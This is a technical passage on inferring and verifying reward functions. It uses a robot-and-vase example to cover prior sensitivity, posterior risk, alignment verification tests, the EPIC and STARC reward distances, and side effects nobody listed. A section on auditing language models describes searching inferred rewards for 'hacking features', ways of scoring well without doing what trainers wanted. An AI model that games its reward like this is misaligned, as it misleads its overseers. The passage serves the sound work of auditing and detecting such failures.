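### Refitting under other encodings and priors

Refitting with a feature in another unit checks that the designer converted the prior correctly and that the optimiser didn't stop too early. Changing the prior itself may change the exchange rate, and the size of that change shows how much of the rate came from the demonstrations.

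The prior in the table is a Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation given in steps per vase. The demonstrations contain either ten unbroken vases in the far room, or nine avoidances and one breakage in the near room.

| Prior standard deviation | Fitted rate, far room | Fitted rate, near room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 steps | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| 4 steps | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 steps | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 20 steps | 5.2 | 6.1 |

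The far-room estimate changes almost tenfold, and the robot's choice in the near room changes with it. The near-room estimate always leads to the detour. A designer who had only the far-room trips should conclude that the prior determines the robot's choice.

This test should use only priors that someone could reasonably hold. With a prior standard deviation of 0.2 steps, even the near-room trips would give a rate of 0.12, but someone who held that prior would already be nearly certain that vases are worthless.

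An inferred weight can stay the same under different priors and still be wrong. In the near room, where the screen hid the detour, unlimited data would lead to the same wrong weight under any of these priors. Changing the prior doesn't test the learner's assumptions about what the person could see, what they noticed, or which features matter to them.

### Calculating the risk from the posterior

The posterior gives the probability that acting on the fitted weight is a mistake. In the near room, taking the 4-step route is a mistake if the true vase weight is below −1. With a unit Gaussian prior, the probability of this is 16 percent before the far-room trips and 23 percent after them. Averaged over the whole posterior, the mistake reduces reward by 0.12 units per trip, equivalent to about a quarter of a step.

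That loss looks negligible only because the prior nearly rules out large penalties. If the prior's standard deviation is 20 steps instead of 2, the same trips give a probability of 88 percent and an average loss of 6.7 units. A designer therefore learns more from seeing both numbers under several priors than from a single expected loss.

After the near-room trips, the robot takes the detour. The posterior with the unit prior gives a 7 percent chance that the detour is unnecessary, in which case the person loses at most a couple of steps and the vase is still safe.

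Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar calculation to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. They measure regret as a share of what a random policy would lose:

regret = (V\* − V(π)) / (V\* − V(random))

Here V\* is the value of the best policy, V(π) is the value of the robot's policy, and V(random) is the value of a policy that acts at random. The robot draws many rewards from the posterior, computes its regret under each one, and finds the level that 95 percent of these regrets fall below. It then adds a margin because the sample is finite. When the result falls below the designer's threshold, the robot reports that it needs no more demonstrations.

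The robot's computed regret depends heavily on the environment it uses for the calculation. After ten far-room trips, the 95 percent level in the far room is zero, because the 4-step route is best under practically every plausible vase weight. In the near room, the same demonstrations give 0.88, assuming the random policy picks each route equally often, so the robot could be doing almost as badly as that policy. The near-room trips bring this down to 0.11. To check for side effects, the robot has to run the calculation in rooms where it could gain something by causing the harm.

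In simulated gridworld and driving tasks, the method almost always stopped at the right time, and it needed at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations than a rule that held some out for validation. In a study with 11 people, it needed demonstrations in 22 percent of the gridworld's states, compared with 45 and 64 percent for two simpler stopping rules. Participants' ratings of the resulting policies didn't differ significantly. An older guarantee from Abbeel and Ng's paper would have required more than 1.6 million demonstrations to reach a regret of 0.1.

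This is good evidence that the bound is practical when the model is right. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot shares the demonstrator's features. If the robot's only feature is the number of steps, it calculates zero regret for the 4-step route under every negative step weight, and the calculation doesn't include the vase.

### Value alignment verification

A designer who already knows what a robot should value can test the robot with very few questions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare such a test to a driving test, which is the same for every candidate. They call a policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, its expected return under the human's reward is within ε of the best policy's. Exact alignment means ε is zero.

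For linear rewards with shared features, the test is a set of inequalities. At each state, the designer subtracts the feature expectations of every worse action from those of the best action under the human's reward. If the robot's weights give every difference a positive value, every policy that is best for the robot is also best for the human. Brown and colleagues call the set of weights that pass this test the "aligned reward polytope".

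If we treat the choice of route in the near room as one decision, with a step weight of a and a vase weight of b, the test has two inequalities:

2a − b > 0 (the detour beats the 4-step route)

−4a > 0 (the detour beats the 10-step route)

The far-room reward gives −1 + 0.27 = −0.73 in the first inequality and fails. The near-room reward gives −1 + 3.07 = 2.07 and passes. The inequalities must be strict, because a reward of zero everywhere makes both the detour and breaking the vase optimal. A test built in the far room would accept any vase weight below +3 (with a = −0.5), so this method also depends on the room.

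The designer can get the same kind of inequality without access to the robot's weights by checking which of two trajectories the robot prefers. If it prefers a detour of five extra steps to breaking a vase, but prefers breaking the vase to a detour of seven, its exchange rate is between five and seven steps per vase.

Brown and colleagues tried this in a gridworld with a goal, ordinary ground and water. Two preference questions were enough to verify any robot that maximises a linear reward on those features. In a simulated driving task, they first learned the human's preferences and then built the test from them. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every reward correctly, one of them with only six questions. A pilot with real human preferences reached 72 percent accuracy, which is too low to certify a robot that works around fragile things, though the pilot was a small first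 attempt.

They also prove that two questions can verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, whatever its dynamics. But the tester must be able to build any environment and observe the robot's entire optimal policy in it. The linear tests' main assumption is again that the human and the robot share features. If the designer's reward omits the vase, no inequality in the test will include it.

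### Distances between reward functions

In a benchmark, where the researcher knows the true reward, it is possible to measure how far the learned reward is from it without training a policy. A direct comparison of the numbers doesn't work, because shaping and rescaling can change every number without changing any preference. Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), deals with this in two stages. First it puts each reward into a standard form:

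C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any potential shaping cancels out of C(R). Then EPIC computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A small distance limits how much reward the learned policy can lose, even in environments with different dynamics. But this limit grows with a factor K, which must be at least the ratio of how often an optimal policy makes a transition to how often the coverage distribution contains it, for every transition. If the robot would regularly break vases but the coverage distribution contains almost no transitions where a vase breaks, K is very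 large and the limit is too loose to be useful.

A short calculation shows why the distance can miss a rare harm. Suppose two rewards in standard form differ only on the transition that breaks a vase, where they differ by δ. Let q be the small share of transitions on which this happens, and let s be the standard deviation of the reward. Then 1 − ρ is about δ²q/(2s²), so

D ≈ δ√q / (2s)

With δ = 3, s = 1 and one breakage in 10,000 transitions, the distance is only 0.015. If breakages are a hundred times rarer in the data, the distance is ten times smaller, but the loss stays the same in a room where breaking the vase saves time.

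Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this weakness. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it pays more than the goal does. The table compares it with two ordinary learned rewards in the maze:

| Reward | Distance, random exploration | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture of both | Return after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
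| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than either learned reward did, both under random exploration and under expert behaviour, yet it produced by far the worst policy. Mixing expert and random actions revealed the problem because the expert's actions took the agent around the wall and the random ones then took it off the path. To check for a harm such as breaking objects, a designer can deliberately include examples of it in the coverage distribution.

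Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Skalse and Abate use these distances in their results on misspecification. The standard form here removes shaping and also the uneven floor's ambiguity between penalties for drops and for crossings. One version is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the value of some fixed policy, such as acting at random, and S′ is drawn from the environment's actual dynamics. Dividing c(R) by its length removes the scale, and the distance between the results is the STARC distance. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small loss relative to the total reward at stake.

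Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the matching STARC distance, or 0.873 when STARC used a different measure of length.

STARC distance depends on the dynamics, so each value applies to only one environment. In the vase example, again treating the choice of route as one decision, the STARC distance between the person's reward and the far-room reward is 0.15 in the far room and 1.22 in the near room, on a scale from 0 to 2. The two rewards favor nearly the same behavior in the far room but very different behavior in the near room, so the designer should measure the distance in the environment where the robot will work.

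These distances are harder to compute in large environments. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues' estimate put two equivalent rewards 0.90 apart instead of zero, although it still ranked the rewards they tested in the expected order. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out a different problem with EPIC, whose standard form evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where the values may be inaccurate. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that most transitions may be missing from the sample. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Their distance handles such gaps better, but it can't compare how two rewards treat a breakage that isn't in the sample.

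Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare the inferred one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering the rewards that different methods have learned, since a large cluster is more likely to be correct. But agreement seems to be weak evidence that a reward avoids a harm when all the methods learned from similar demonstrations. For example, several learners trained on the far room would learn similar rewards and still break the vase.

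### Inspecting a learned reward

When the reward is a neural network, a person may not be able to interpret any of its weights. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) uses saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image the reward is most sensitive to, and then feeds the network hand-made images. The maps help in forming hypotheses, which the hand-made images can then test. To check whether the reward penalizes breaking the vase, the designer would take a picture of the room, replace the intact vase with a broken one and compare the rewards for the two images.

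A gradient-based map by itself can be misleading because it measures the effect of small changes, and breaking a vase is a large one. The reward may be flat around the intact vase and still fall sharply when the vase breaks. The designer also can't learn from a picture of a room with no vase whether the reward depends on vases.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) applies the idea to behaviour by comparing the rewards of a trajectory and an altered version of it. This works for any kind of reward function, whereas restricting the reward to a readable form such as a decision tree can make it perform worse. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write candidate rewards as computer code, then improved them by evolutionary search until they explained the demonstrations. These readable rewards still led to strong policies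 in tests that included simulated robots and Android phone tasks. If no line of the code mentions vases, a designer can see this and add one, which is useful because careful demonstrations are unlikely to produce such a line.

### Auditing rewards inferred from language models

Researchers have recently applied IRL to language models to find out what objectives the models learned in training, using the models' outputs as demonstrations. *IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructs the objective that a model learned from human feedback as a separate reward network, then searches that network for "hacking features", which correspond to ways of scoring well without doing what the trainers wanted.

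Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, give the most detailed account of how such an audit could work. They trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. The auditor receives pairs of completions for the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original, and infers a linear reward under which the trained model's completions score higher. The features are the model's internal representation of the text. The auditor estimates a posterior over the reward's weights, checks where that posterior is uncertain, and then trains the original model on the inferred reward to see whether it behaves like the first trained model.

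For a model with 8 billion parameters, the inferred reward picked the trained model's completion in 77 percent of pairs and separated toxic from non-toxic text well. Bou and colleagues also added irrelevant marker words to some prompts and tested how well three measures detected the affected completions, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. The variance of the reward across the posterior, which measures uncertainty, scored about 0.87, compared with up to about 0.7 for the average inferred reward and about 0.56 for the toxicity of the output.

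Bou and colleagues divided the data into five rounds and updated the posterior after each one. When they retrained a model on the first round's reward, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", a failure that prediction scores might have missed. From the second round on, the text was fluent and toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true reward.

Bou and colleagues also treat a narrower posterior as evidence that the reward is better identified. This inference needs some caution because their approximation ignores correlations between weights. For the vase on the rug, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, so with a unit Gaussian prior on each, neither weight's standard deviation can fall below 0.71. But after 99 units of information about the sum, an approximation of this kind gives 0.10 for each weight, as if the data had separated them. A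 designer who audits a harm should therefore also compute the posterior with correlations included, at least for the features that tend to occur with that harm.

The tests covered toxicity and, in a second experiment, helpfulness, in models with at most 8 billion parameters. In both, the auditors knew what the training had rewarded. That is a sensible way to validate a method, but it gives little evidence about whether the method can find unintended objectives, which are what an auditor looking for side effects wants to find.

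### Harms that nobody listed

Every check so far requires someone to name the harm, or at least measure it. A designer can compute an exchange rate for vases only after thinking of vases, and a robot with a perfect vase weight may still short out the electrical socket. Gleave and colleagues note more generally that a test that treats the reward as a black box can predict behaviour only on the transitions the tester visits. Testing in more rooms doesn't help if the designer scores them all with the same incomplete list of harms.

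Testing can still find some of these harms. The designer can record everything measurable about the room before and after each trip, do the same while the robot stands still for as long as a trip takes, and list every difference. Most will be harmless, such as the robot's own position, but the list would include a dead socket even if nobody had thought of sockets. General measures such as relative reachability and attainable utility preservation can sort the list by how many options each change removed. Their main weakness as penalties was that they couldn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, but here a person can make that judgment. Neither method finds damage that the sensors don't record.

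Uncertainty in the inferred reward can also help locate problems. Bou and colleagues found that the variance of their inferred reward had a correlation of 0.989 with a completion's distance from the training data. Part of this correlation follows from the method, because the variance of a linear reward grows with the size of the features. The variance is still useful, because the robot can use it to recognize a situation unlike anything in the demonstrations, then stop and report it. But if the robot's features can't distinguish a live socket from a dead one, the variance will be the same for both.

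People watching the robot can notice harms that nobody listed, as happened in He and Dragan's driving study. They can also put a rough upper limit on how often the robot causes harm. If they see no harm on 300 trips in rooms drawn at random from those where the robot will work, they can be 95 percent confident that it causes a noticeable harm on fewer than 1 percent of such trips. At a rate just under that limit, a robot that makes 20 trips a day in a house would still cause a harm about every five days, so expensive vases should stay out of reach until the observers have watched many more trips.
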